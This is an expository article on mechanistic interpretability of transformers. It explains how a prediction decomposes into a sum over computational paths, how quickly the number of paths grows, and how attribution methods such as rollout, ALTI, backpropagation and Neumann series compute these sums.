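# Counting, summing and pruning the computational paths of a transformer

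## A transformer as a graph of additive contributions

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Its input is a text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and its output is a score for every token that could come next. It computes these scores through a series of layers, often dozens, each containing components. A component contributes to the computation mostly by computing a vector and adding it to those already there. A prediction is therefore a sum, and with some care one can write it as a sum over paths, where each path is an unbroken chain of steps from an input token to the output. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

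Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations. They use these sums to work out which parts of a prompt and of the model produced a particular prediction. To do this, they need methods for adding up the influence of paths without listing each one, and for reducing the graph of the whole computation to one a person can read. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues developed the way of writing the transformer that many of these methods start from, using toy models of at most two layers, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). They credit earlier work with much of the mathematics.

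### The residual stream

The first step of the computation replaces each token with a vector, its embedding. From then on every token position has a running vector, the residual stream, to which the components add their outputs. A layer holds two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP, also called a feed-forward network) transforms the vector at each position separately. If x is the residual stream on entering a layer, then

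x′ = x + Attn(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

and x″ goes on to the next layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, unroll this recursion over all layers. The stream at any depth equals the embedding plus the output of every attention block and every MLP so far. At the top, a matrix called the unembedding turns the last position's stream into logits, the raw scores for the next token. Because that step is linear apart from a final normalisation, each component has its own additive share of each logit, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out in full.

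This sum has only one term per component. The output of a block in layer 10 depends on what the blocks in layers 1 to 9 added, but the sum doesn't show how much of that output originated from each token. To find the paths, we expand each term by tracing where its input came from.

*Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes newer architectures in which a block reads a weighted sum of earlier outputs instead of their plain sum, with the weights set by learned attention over depth. The block's input is still a sum of contributions, but each term has a coefficient that any analysis of paths must include.

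### What an attention head adds

An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel. Implementations usually stack the heads' results and multiply the stack by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that this equals giving each head its own smaller matrix and adding up the results. The output of one head at position t is

Σⱼ a(t, j) · W_OV · xⱼ

where j runs over the positions up to and including t, and xⱼ is the residual stream at position j (after normalisation, on which more below).

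The formula separates a head's computation into two sides. The query-key (QK) side produces the attention weights a(t, j), which determine where the head reads. The head computes a query vector from position t and a key vector from each position j, takes the dot product of the query with each key, and applies a softmax, which turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The output-value (OV) side is the matrix W_OV, the product of the head's value and output matrices, which determines what the head moves from the positions it reads.

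This separation causes an odd kind of error, which Elhage and colleagues often saw in the trained weights of their one-layer models. Suppose a single head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". In both cases it reads from "keep", and what it writes depends only on the word it reads from, so it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

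### Nodes, edges and paths

We can use these parts to draw the computation as a graph. A node is a point in the computation, and an edge is one direct contribution from one node to another. In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) use the residual stream at each position after each attention block and after each MLP as the nodes. Every node above the embeddings is the sum of its incoming vectors. For a node just after an attention block, these are the previous residual stream at the same position and one vector a(t, j) · W_OV · xⱼ for each head and source token. With 12 heads and 20 tokens, the node at the last position is the sum of 12 × 20 + 1 = 241 vectors.

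A path is an unbroken sequence of edges from an input to the output. If every edge is linear, the path has a weight equal to the product of its steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) defines these steps for paths through attention. A step that only carries the stream up one layer is the identity, and a step through a head is the attention weight times that head's OV matrix. The product of the steps is a linear map, and the sum of these maps over all paths from one point to another is the total linear effect of the first on the second. In this section, path length means the number of non-identity steps.

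Two layers with one head each are enough to see it. If A and B stand for the linear maps of the two heads, then

(I + B)(I + A)x = x + Ax + Bx + BAx

The product on the left, with one factor per layer, expands into the sum on the right, with one term per path: the direct path, a path through each head alone, and a path through both. Elhage and colleagues call the composite BA a virtual attention head because it has its own attention pattern and OV matrix. If each head reads from the previous token, BA reads from two tokens back.

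The number of nodes and edges depends on the size of the units treated as nodes. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), the model has two attention blocks, two MLPs and a final linear map. Each of these reads from the embedding and from everything before it, which makes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 edges. The paper also splits attention into queries, keys and a weighted sum, and tracks what the second attention block passes on from each of its three inputs. This raises the number of edges into the final map from five to seven. Ameisen and colleagues use much smaller units called features, which are learned directions of activity that often match a recognisable concept. Single MLP neurons can also serve as nodes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 100 of them suffice to control a model's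 behaviour on a test of subject–verb agreement. Smaller units are usually easier to interpret, but there are far more paths between them.

### Freezing attention and normalisation

The product of steps only makes sense if the steps are linear. Attention is not linear, because its weights come out of a softmax and depend on the same vectors that the head moves. Frozen attention avoids this problem. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a thought experiment in which the model runs twice. The first run records every attention weight, and the second uses those weights as constants, whatever the queries and keys would have given. Each head then multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers and a fixed matrix, so in a model without MLPs the logits become a linear function of the tokens (setting normalisation aside).

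Layer normalisation is the other obstacle. Before a block reads the stream, the model subtracts from the vector x its mean μ, divides by its standard deviation σ, multiplies each entry by a learned number and adds a learned bias. Subtracting the mean is linear, and so is the entry-by-entry scaling. Only the division causes trouble, because σ depends on x. If one holds σ at the value it took on the prompt, everything except the constant bias collapses into a single matrix, which Ferrando and Voita write out as

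L = (1/σ) · diag(γ) · (I − J/n)

where γ holds the learned scalings, n is the number of entries in the vector, and J is a matrix of ones. Many current models use RMSNorm, a variant without the centering step, and there the last factor drops out.

A small example shows the effect of freezing σ. Ignoring the learned parameters, suppose the stream is (4, 0), the sum of two contributions, (3, 0) and (1, 0). Its mean is 2 and σ is 2, so normalisation gives (1, −1). With σ frozen at 2, the contributions become (0.75, −0.75) and (0.25, −0.25), which add up to (1, −1) and keep their ratio of three to one. Normalising each contribution separately would turn both into (1, −1), making their sum twice as large as it should be.

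Each normalisation rescales all the paths that pass through it by the same factor, but that factor differs between layers and prompts, so Elhage and colleagues warn against comparing paths that run through different sets of layers. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that when attention and normalisation are both frozen, the direct effect of one node on another can be calculated exactly. This direct effect leaves out any influence the node has on where later heads attend.

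### Why MLPs block the expansion

An MLP multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The nonlinear function acts on the sum of the contributions, not on each one separately. For example, if a unit passes on only the part of its input above 1, contributions of 1 and 0.5 together produce an output of 0.5, but either alone would produce 0. How much of the 0.5 belongs to each path therefore depends on the rule chosen for dividing it.

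One response is to leave the MLP whole. Ferrando and Voita give each MLP a single edge at each position, counting its output as one contribution without tracing it to parts of the input. They note that these edges generally score higher than those of attention heads, as one would expect when the attention block is split into hundreds of pieces and the MLP is not split at all.

Another option is to freeze the nonlinearity too. In the example, the output is one third of the input, so fixing the factor at 1/3 credits 0.33 to the first contribution and 0.17 to the second. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, did the equivalent for entire models, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, by holding the gating part of each MLP constant together with the attention weights and the normalisation. The resulting linear map reproduced the model's output vector with a relative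 error of about one in a million at 32-bit precision, but only for a single input. If the toy unit's input rises from 1.5 to 1.6, its true output is 0.6, whereas the frozen factor gives 0.53. Golden reports the same limitation for the full models, where the map holds at the prompt for which it was computed but not in the neighbourhood. The reconstruction therefore shows that the pieces add up to the output, but not that the model would respond to a change in the way the pieces suggest.

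*Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses truncated Taylor series instead of a frozen factor. The method recovers separate paths through nonlinear blocks but leaves a remainder, which in general does not vanish no matter how many terms are used.

Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLPs with a transcoder, a network trained to imitate the MLPs' outputs using features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature reads from and writes to the residual stream linearly, and the only remaining nonlinearity is the feature's own activation threshold. The input to that threshold is then exactly the sum of the feature's incoming edges. Whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce goes into separate error nodes, which have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) builds its graphs in much the same way, holding all the nonlinearities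 between features constant.

### Three blocks worked by hand

Shrink the residual stream to a single number and let each block be linear, so that it adds a fixed multiple of its input, its gain. Take three blocks with gains 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and an input of 1. The stream grows to 1.5, then to 1.8, then to 1.98:

1.5 × 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.98

The output is the sum 1 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.18, the input plus what each block added. Writing each factor as 1 plus the block's gain and multiplying out gives one term for each path, and each path either enters or skips each block. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) presents image-recognition networks this way in a diagram, using three blocks as an example and labeling each path with a binary code.

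| Blocks entered | Path length | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | 0.01 |

Paths of length zero, one, two and three contribute 1, 0.8, 0.17 and 0.01 respectively. The third block's 0.18 is the sum of four paths: 0.1 directly from the input, 0.05 through block 1, 0.02 through block 2, and 0.01 through both. Paths of length zero and one supply 1.8 of the total 1.98, but only because the gains are small. With three gains of 2, the total would be 27, and the contributions by length would be 1, 6, 12 and 8.

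In a real model the gains are matrices and the contributions are vectors, some of which point in opposite directions and partly cancel, but Chen and colleagues show that a linear residual network expands in the same pattern. The sum is easy to write down but soon becomes too long to read. A fourth block would double the table, and in a transformer the paths also branch across heads and source tokens at every layer. Ameisen and colleagues report that their graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts, and each edge may belong to many paths. One can compute the total with matrix operations, without listing the paths, or keep only part of the graph and lose some of the contributions.

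## How the number of paths grows

The three-block example had eight paths, one for each way of entering or skipping the blocks. Each additional block doubles the number, so L blocks have 2^L paths. Path length still means the number of non-identity steps.

GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, each with an attention block and an MLP. That makes 24 blocks and 2^24 = 16,777,216 paths. Veit and colleagues point out that deleting a block halves the number of paths, because it removes every path that enters the block. Deleting ten blocks from their 54-block image-recognition network leaves 2^44 of the original 2^54 paths, or about one in a thousand. (They give the factor as roughly one in a million, but 2^10 is only 1,024.) The network's error was still around 0.2 after the ten deletions, so the number of paths is a poor guide to how much they matter.

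### Heads and MLPs

Splitting each attention block into heads adds options per layer. *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) studies networks of L attention layers with H heads each. Without skip connections, every path goes through one head in every layer, so there are H^L paths. With skip connections, a path can also bypass a layer, which gives 1 + H options per layer and (1 + H)^L paths.

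The same total comes out if we sort the paths by length. To build a path through exactly k heads, choose the k layers in which it enters a head, then choose one of the H heads in each of those layers. There are C(L, k) ways to do the first, where C(L, k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of L, and H^k ways to do the second. The number of such paths is therefore

C(L, k) · H^k

and by the binomial theorem these numbers add up to (1 + H)^L. With 12 heads per layer, as in GPT-2 small, they are:

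| Heads on the path | 12 layers | 24 layers | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 1 | 144 | 288 | 2 times |
| 2 | 9,504 | 39,744 | 4.2 times |
| 3 | 380,160 | 3,497,472 | 9.2 times |
| any number | 2.3 × 10^13 | 5.4 × 10^26 | 2.3 × 10^13 times |

The rows for two and three heads count virtual attention heads, which are composites of heads in different layers. Elhage and colleagues note that the number of two-head composites grows quadratically with the number of layers, and the number of three-head composites grows cubically, because C(L, 2) = L(L − 1)/2 is roughly L²/2 and C(L, 3) is roughly L³/6. For any fixed k, the growth is only polynomial. The total number of paths grows exponentially because a deeper model also allows longer paths. In GPT-2 small, about three quarters of all paths run through 11 or 12 heads.

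An MLP after each attention layer doubles the options per layer, because a path can enter the MLP or skip it. The total is then (2(1 + H))^L. For GPT-2 small, the count rises from 13^12 ≈ 2.3 × 10^13 to 26^12 ≈ 9.5 × 10^16. Listing them all at a million paths per second would take about three thousand years.

### Token positions

These totals count each path through a head once, no matter which tokens the head reads from. To trace a prediction back to particular words, we must also track positions.

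Nearly all current language models are causal, meaning a head can read only from its own position or earlier ones. The positions along a path therefore never decrease. If a path has k attention steps and ends at position n, the k positions before the last can be any non-decreasing sequence of whole numbers from 1 to n. For two steps ending at position 3, there are six such sequences: (1,1), (1,2), (1,3), (2,2), (2,3) and (3,3).

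To count them in general, notice that only one non-decreasing order exists for any given collection of numbers. It's enough to know how often each position occurs. Write a row of k marks, one per step, and put n − 1 dividers among them, so that the marks before the first divider stand for position 1, those between the first and second dividers for position 2, and so on. Every arrangement of these n + k − 1 symbols gives one sequence, and an arrangement is just a choice of which k symbols are marks. The number of position sequences is

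C(n + k − 1, k)

which for n = 3 and k = 2 is C(4, 2) = 6.

*What makes Models Compositional?* (Ram, Klinger and Gray, 2024) counts paths one block at a time. Starting from only the first token, it finds one path to any position after one block, l paths to position l after two blocks, and l(l + 1)/2 after three. Adding the counts for all the other starting tokens gives the formula above. Without the causal restriction, each step could read from any of the n positions, so there would be n^k sequences. For 12 steps and 100 tokens, the restriction reduces the number of sequences from 10^24 to about 3.9 × 10^15.

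Multiplying by the choices of layers and heads gives C(L, k) · H^k · C(n + k − 1, k) paths through exactly k heads. For GPT-2 small on a 100-token prompt, summing over k gives about 3.9 × 10^28 paths, or about 1.6 × 10^32 with the MLPs included.

Far more of these paths start at early tokens than at late ones. Of the 12-step sequences that end at position 100, one starts at token 100, 12 start at token 99, about 4 × 10^11 start at token 50, and about 4 × 10^14 start at token 1. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) derives an upper bound on how sensitive the final representation is to each input token, and the bound is a weighted sum over these sequences. The paper uses this bound to explain a failure of Google's Gemini 1.5. When asked for the last element of a string of ones ending in a zero, the model began to answer "one" when the string was only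 300 elements long, but it found a zero at the start of such a string much more easily.

The number of paths can't explain this alone, because every attention step also multiplies a path's contribution by an attention weight. None of these weights is exactly zero, because they come from a softmax. Lee and Clark (2026) point out in *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* that a token can therefore attend only weakly to an earlier one and still receive its information through the tokens in between, and that it can't reduce only that part of what they pass on.

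Even before training, a token's share of the weight can differ from its share of the paths. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) considers an untrained model in which each position attends equally to itself and to everything before it, so a step arriving at position i has weight 1/i. Of the six sequences above, the three that start at token 1 have weights 1/3, 1/6 and 1/9. Token 1 therefore has half of the paths but 11/18 (61%) of the weight, while token 2 has 5/18 and token 3 has 2/18.

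The paper then adds residual connections, so that each layer passes on a mixture of the old stream and the attention output. It groups the paths by how many layers use attention. If the mixture is half and half, our three tokens end up with 23/72, 17/72 and 32/72. The last token gains most from the residual connections because only it has a path that skips attention in every layer. The middle token ends up with the least, although it and the last token now have four paths each.

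### Why there are far fewer edges

Each new layer adds edges to the graph but multiplies the number of paths. The small model in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, with four blocks and a final linear map, has 15 edges and 16 paths, so the difference hardly matters at that size. In general, if each of B blocks reads directly from the embedding and from every earlier block, there are (B + 1)(B + 2)/2 edges and 2^B paths. GPT-2 small has 24 blocks, which gives 325 edges and almost 17 million paths.

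Published edge counts for the same model can differ a lot, mostly because researchers draw the inputs to a head differently. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) gives 2,041 edges for GPT-2 small at the level of heads. We get the same total if all the heads in a layer share one set of incoming edges, with 870 edges into the attention layers, 1,014 into the MLPs and 157 into the output. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) counts 32,491 edges, with separate incoming edges for each head's query, key and value. Of these, 28,512 run from one head to another, three times the 9,504 pairs of heads in the earlier table.

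Giving each token position its own nodes increases the number further. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports that GPT-2 small has about 590,000 edges on average for short prompts that test whether the model can tell which of two named people receives something. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has about 25.7 million on the same task.

The count in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) needs checking before we use it. The paper builds the graph as Ferrando and Voita do, with one edge per head for each pair of source and target tokens. For a model with 32 layers and 32 heads and a prompt of 100 tokens, it reports 6,302 nodes and 5,022,103 edges. But 100 tokens form 100 × 101/2 = 5,050 causal pairs, so there would be 32 × 32 × 5,050 = 5,171,200 attention edges alone, which is more than the reported total.

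The figures agree if the last layer includes only the edges that lead to the final token, the only position that matters for the next-token prediction. Each of the other 31 layers has 32 × 5,050 attention edges plus 300 more, since every token has an MLP edge and two residual edges. The last layer has 32 × 100 + 3. Then

31 × (161,600 + 300) + 3,203 = 5,022,103

The same convention gives 100 + 31 × 200 + 2 = 6,302 nodes. Kervadec and colleagues don't state this convention, but both totals match theirs exactly. Keeping every position in the last layer would add only about 3% more edges.

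With L layers, H heads and n tokens, the full causal graph has L(H · n(n + 1)/2 + 3n) edges. Doubling the number of layers doubles the number of edges, and doubling the prompt length roughly quadruples it. The table compares these edge counts with the path counts from the formulas above.

| Model | Units | Edges | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small in-context learning model | blocks | 15 | 16 |
| GPT-2 small | blocks | 325 | 1.7 × 10^7 |
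| GPT-2 small | heads and MLPs | 2,041 | 9.5 × 10^16 |
| GPT-2 small | the same, with separate queries, keys and values | 32,491 | 2.7 × 10^22 |
| Qwen3-4B | heads and MLPs | about 44,000 | 3 × 10^65 |
| 32 layers, 32 heads, 100 tokens | head-and-position pairs, MLPs | 5,022,103 | 3 × 10^88 |

Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba with 36 layers of 32 heads, has 22 times as many edges as GPT-2 small according to *Circuit Condensation*, but it has more than 10^48 times as many paths. In the row with separate queries and keys, unlike the others, many paths enter a head through the query or the key. These paths influence where the head reads, but they aren't terms in the sum that frozen attention gives.

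### When the expansion is exact

Whether an output is a sum of 2^L or (1 + H)^L separate terms depends on the blocks. It is if they are all linear. Dong and colleagues prove that the output of a stack of attention layers is also a sum over paths, in which each term multiplies the input by a product of attention matrices and a product of weight matrices. The weight matrices are constants, but the attention matrices apply only to the given prompt, as with frozen attention, so changing the prompt can alter many terms at once.

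With nonlinear blocks such as MLPs, the only sum that is exact in general has one term per block, plus the input. Veit and colleagues write out three blocks f₁, f₂ and f₃ in full:

y₃ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) + f₃(y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)))

The input y₀ appears eight times, once for each path. Four of those appearances are inside f₃, which acts on their sum, and its output need not split into a separate term for each. The diagram therefore has eight paths, but the output has only four additive terms. Chen and colleagues make this distinction, observing that the number of terms in the unrolled forward computation grows linearly with depth, while the number in the gradient grows exponentially. By the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to the input is a product with one factor I + J per block, where J is the matrix of that block's derivatives on the given input.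 This product expands exactly into 2^L terms, even when the blocks are nonlinear.

To recover 2^L terms for the output itself, Chen and colleagues use jets. The jet of a function at some centre is its Taylor expansion around that point, cut off after a chosen degree, called the order. At order zero it is just the function's value at the centre, and at order one it adds the slope. Take two blocks that compute γ₁ and γ₂, with input x:

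h₂ = x + γ₁(x) + γ₂(x + γ₁(x))

The last term mixes a path that skips the first block with a path that enters it. To separate them, the method expands γ₂ twice, around x alone and around γ₁(x) alone, evaluates both jets at the full sum, and takes a weighted average:

γ₂(x + γ₁(x)) = w₁ · (jet of γ₂ at x) + w₂ · (jet of γ₂ at γ₁(x)) + remainder

where w₁ and w₂ add up to one. This leaves four pieces, one for each path: x skips both blocks, γ₁(x) enters only the first, the first jet stands for the path through the second block only, and the second jet stands for the path through both. The final normalisation is nonlinear as well, so the method expands it around these four pieces in the same way, which produces another remainder. Every additional block doubles the number of pieces, and a network of L blocks ends up with 2^L paths.

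A small example shows how the remainder behaves. Suppose γ₂ computes 1/(1 + z), a division a bit like the one in normalisation, x is 3, and the first block adds 0.5. The correct output of the second block is 1/4.5 ≈ 0.222. With equal weights, the expansion gives:

| Order | Jet at 3 | Jet at 0.5 | Average | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.667 | 0.458 | −0.236 |
| 1 | 0.219 | −0.667 | −0.224 | 0.446 |
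| 2 | 0.223 | 2.000 | 1.111 | −0.889 |
| 3 | 0.222 | −3.333 | −1.556 | 1.778 |

The jet at 3 converges to the right answer almost immediately. The jet at 0.5 has a remainder that grows with every order, because its series converges only within a distance of 1.5 and the input, 3.5, is at a distance of 3.

Putting all the weight on the better jet would shrink the remainder to about 0.003 at order one, but the path through both blocks would then get no credit. The equation holds for any weights, as long as the remainder changes to match. A path's share therefore depends partly on the analyst's choice, as it did when we froze the factor of a nonlinear unit. Chen and colleagues either set the weights equal or fit them to make the remainder small on a given input. They regard the expansions as rewriting the network, not approximating it, although in their experiments the expanded logits sometimes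 point in almost the same direction as the original ones. In a linear network the remainder is zero and the method gives the ordinary sum over 2^L paths.

Chen and colleagues also suggest that 2^L may be too low. Each jet of order one or higher is a sum of terms of different degrees, and one could count each degree as a separate path. Residual networks might then behave like "super-exponential" collections of shallower functions, an idea they leave for later work. Such growth could come from terms of degree two, which multiply contributions in pairs. N contributions form N² ordered pairs, so the number of terms could roughly square at each block instead of doubling. But a term of degree two joins two chains of steps at one block, so it doesn't fit the definition of a path as a single unbroken chain.

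## Summing over all paths with matrix products and Neumann series

Listing the paths of GPT-2 small would take thousands of years, but computing the sum of their contributions is quick. In the three-block example, the contributions of the eight paths sum to 1.98. The product 1.5 × 1.2 × 1.1 is also 1.98 and takes only two multiplications. The results match because multiplication distributes over addition, which means that ab + ac = a(b + c), so a factor shared by many paths has to be multiplied only once.

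### Products of layers

With the nonlinearities frozen on a prompt, block l adds A_l·x to the residual stream, where A_l is a matrix, and L blocks turn the input x into

(I + A_L) ··· (I + A₂)(I + A₁)x

To find only the total over the 2^L paths, we can work from right to left without expanding the brackets. We apply the first block and add its output to the stream, then do the same with the second block on the result, and so on. This takes L matrix-vector multiplications. It is the model's forward pass with the nonlinearities frozen, so the model already computes the total over all paths.

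To see which inputs the total came from, we multiply from left to right. We start with a row vector that picks out the logit we want to explain, multiply it by (I + A_L), then by (I + A_{L-1}), and so on down to the first layer. Each entry of the final row vector is the summed weight of all paths from the corresponding input entry to the logit.

### Backpropagation as a sum over paths

Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, also works from the output down to the input. *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (Du, Torroba Hennigen et al., 2023) describes it as a sum over paths, using a formula credited to Bauer (1974). Multiplying the derivatives along the edges of each path from a node to the output, then adding up the products for all such paths, gives the derivative of the output with respect to that node.

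One of their examples is the function e^x + (x − y)y. With b = x − y and c = b·y, the output is e^x + c. The variable y affects c directly, with derivative b, and also through b, with derivative −1 × y. At x = 0 and y = 2, each path contributes −2, so the derivative with respect to y is −4. The variable x has one path through e^x, which contributes 1, and one through b and c, which contributes 2, so the derivative with respect to x is 3.

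Backpropagation finds these numbers without listing the paths. It gives the output a score of 1 and every other node a score of 0, then visits the nodes in reverse order. At each node, it multiplies the node's score by the derivative of each incoming edge and adds the product to the score of the node where that edge starts. By the time it visits a node, that node's score already sums the contributions of every path from there to the output. The algorithm uses each edge once, so its running time grows with the number of edges, not the number of paths.

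Du and colleagues point out that the same procedure works with other pairs of operations, as long as one distributes over the other. Replacing the sum with a maximum, for example, gives the highest value of any single path in the same running time. The ordinary gradient can't show whether the total comes mostly from a few paths or is spread over many.

To get a contribution from a gradient, we also have to multiply it by the input's actual value, because the gradient measures how much the output changes per unit of input. Ameisen and colleagues compute the edges of their attribution graphs this way. They freeze the nonlinearities and run a backward pass from a target feature, which sums all the paths that reach it through attention heads and residual connections. They then combine this sum with the source feature's activation and output vector and the target's input vector to get the edge's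 weight. One backward pass gives the edges into the target from every earlier node.

Each edge in an attribution graph can therefore combine many finer paths. If ten attention layers with 12 heads each lie between two features, the edge covers up to 13^10 (about 1.4 × 10^11) sequences of heads and skips, before counting token positions.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

An older and simpler approach uses only the attention weights. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, build a graph whose nodes are the token positions at each layer. Each edge leads from a position in one layer to a position in the next, and its weight comes from the attention matrix W, averaged over the layer's heads. To include the residual connection, they add the identity matrix and halve the result so that each row still sums to one:

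A = 0.5W + 0.5I

If we read each weight as the proportion of information that passes along the edge, a path carries the product of its weights, and the information that one position receives from another is the sum over all paths between them. Multiplying the layers' matrices gives this sum for every pair of positions at once:

R = A_L ··· A₂A₁

Abnar and Zuidema call this attention rollout. Each row of R contains the input tokens' shares of one output position, which sum to one.

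The untrained three-token model in the previous section was a rollout of two layers, although we found the shares by grouping paths. In that model, A has the rows (1, 0, 0), (1/4, 3/4, 0) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). The share of token 1 in the last position is

1/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 1/4 + 2/3 × 1/6 = 23/72

These three products cover all five paths from token 1.

Rollout makes strong assumptions. It fixes the residual connection's share at one half, treats all heads in a layer as equally important, and ignores the vectors that the heads copy. If two heads attend equally strongly to a token, they get the same weight even if one copies a tiny vector from it and the other a large one.

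Abnar and Zuidema also propose attention flow, which treats the weights as capacities, like the widths of pipes. A path can carry no more than its narrowest edge allows, so a path with weights of 0.6 and 0.5 carries up to 0.5, whereas rollout gives it 0.3. A maximum-flow algorithm then finds the largest total amount that can pass between two nodes without exceeding any capacity. This total can be less than the sum of what each path could carry alone, because paths may share edges. For example, two paths that could each carry 0.5 carry only 0.5 together if both use the same edge of capacity 0.5.

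To compare the methods, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. They replaced each token in turn with an "unknown" token and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. They then computed the rank correlation between these changes and each method's scores, averaged over 2,000 sentences:

| Layer | Raw attention | Rollout | Attention flow |
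|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Raw attention in the upper layers gives little information about the input tokens, because each position there already holds a mixture of them. Tracing the weights back to the input fixes much of this problem, at least in this small model. But Abnar and Zuidema also compared the three methods' scores with input gradients on a sentiment task in DistilBERT, a larger pretrained model. None of the methods had an average correlation above 0.14 in the layers they report.

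Attention flow matched or outperformed rollout in the small model, but it takes far longer to compute. Abnar and Zuidema give the running time as proportional to d·n² for rollout and d²·n⁴ for flow, where d is the number of layers and n the number of tokens. The rollout figure fits the work for a single output position, since full matrix products take longer. With 12 layers and 100 tokens, the expression for flow is 120,000 times larger than the one for rollout. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) left attention flow out of its experiments because of the computation required.

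Both methods need a correction in causal models. Abnar and Zuidema's model could attend in both directions, but they warn that in a causal model the scores will favour the earliest tokens, because far more paths start from them. They recommend normalising by the number of positions each token can attend to.

### Contribution matrices in place of attention weights

The multiplication across layers doesn't depend on where the weights come from. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, keep the product but replace each attention matrix with a matrix C of contributions:

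R = C_L ··· C₂C₁

In their method, ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), entry (i, j) of C depends on how close the vector that token j supplies is to the attention block's output at position i. That vector includes the effect of every head's value and output matrices, and for j = i it also includes the residual stream. The split between attention and the residual connection therefore varies from token to token instead of staying at one half, though each row of C still sums to one.

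The improvement over rollout was large. Ferrando and colleagues tested each method on BERT, an encoder, by deleting the tokens the method ranked highest, up to half of the text, and measuring how far the probability of the predicted class fell. In the table, a larger average drop is better. Integrated gradients was the best gradient method on average.

| Task | Rollout | Integrated gradients | ALTI |
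|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, short sentences | 0.074 | 0.223 | 0.317 |
| Sentiment, long film reviews | 0.090 | 0.214 | 0.308 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.108 | 0.315 | 0.372 |

How well summing over all paths works depends on how each edge is scored. In a separate comparison, they kept the product across layers and changed only the scores. Scores based on the length of each token's vector gave a drop of 0.134 on the short sentences, compared with 0.3 for scores based on distance to the output.

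ALTI stops at the last layer's representation, before the classifier. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore can't give different explanations for the class the model chose and a class it rejected. A backward pass can explain each class separately because it starts from a particular logit.

### Powers of the adjacency matrix

Rollout and ALTI need only one matrix per layer because each of their edges runs from one layer to the next. In an attribution graph, an edge can join features that are many layers apart. We therefore use a single adjacency matrix A for all the nodes, where the entry in row v and column u is the weight of the edge from source u to target v. The length of a path in these graphs is the number of edges in it.

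Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN*, a method for editing facts in language models, build up the path sum from this matrix one step at a time. A path of two edges from u to v passes through some node w, and its weight is A(v, w) · A(w, u). The sum over all possible w is

Σ_w A(v, w) · A(w, u) = (A²)(v, u)

since this is how matrix multiplication works. Adding another edge to each of these paths gives A³, which sums all paths of three edges, and in general A^k sums all paths of k edges. The total over all lengths is the Neumann series

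B = A + A² + A³ + ...

and its entry B(v, u) is the indirect influence of u on v. Despite the name, it includes the direct edge.

The three-block example works the same way. The nodes are the input, the three blocks and the output. Each block has an edge from the input and from every earlier block, weighted by the receiving block's gain. The input and all the blocks have edges of weight 1 to the output. The entries of A, A², A³ and A⁴ for the input's influence on the output are 1, 0.8, 0.17 and 0.01. These are the contributions we found earlier for paths of length zero to three, but each path is one edge longer here because it includes the final step to the output.

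We don't need to compute the powers separately. If we multiply I + A + A² + ... + A^k by I − A, nearly everything cancels, leaving I − A^(k+1). If A^(k+1) is zero, the sum in front must be the inverse of I − A. Subtracting I, which stands for the path with no edges, gives

B = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

In an acyclic graph, A^(k+1) does become zero. All edges in an attribution graph lead from earlier to later points in the computation, so a path can't visit the same node twice. With N nodes, no path has more than N − 1 edges, so A^N is zero and the series is finite. In matrix terms, listing the nodes in order of computation puts all the nonzero entries of A on one side of the diagonal. Liu and colleagues prove the formula for matrices whose norm is below one, which makes the powers shrink towards zero. That condition matters in graphs with cycles, but the formula holds for an acyclic graph however large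 its weights are.

The inverse is also just one way of solving a set of equations. Every path to v is either a single edge or a shorter path to some node w followed by the edge from w to v. Therefore

B = A + A·B

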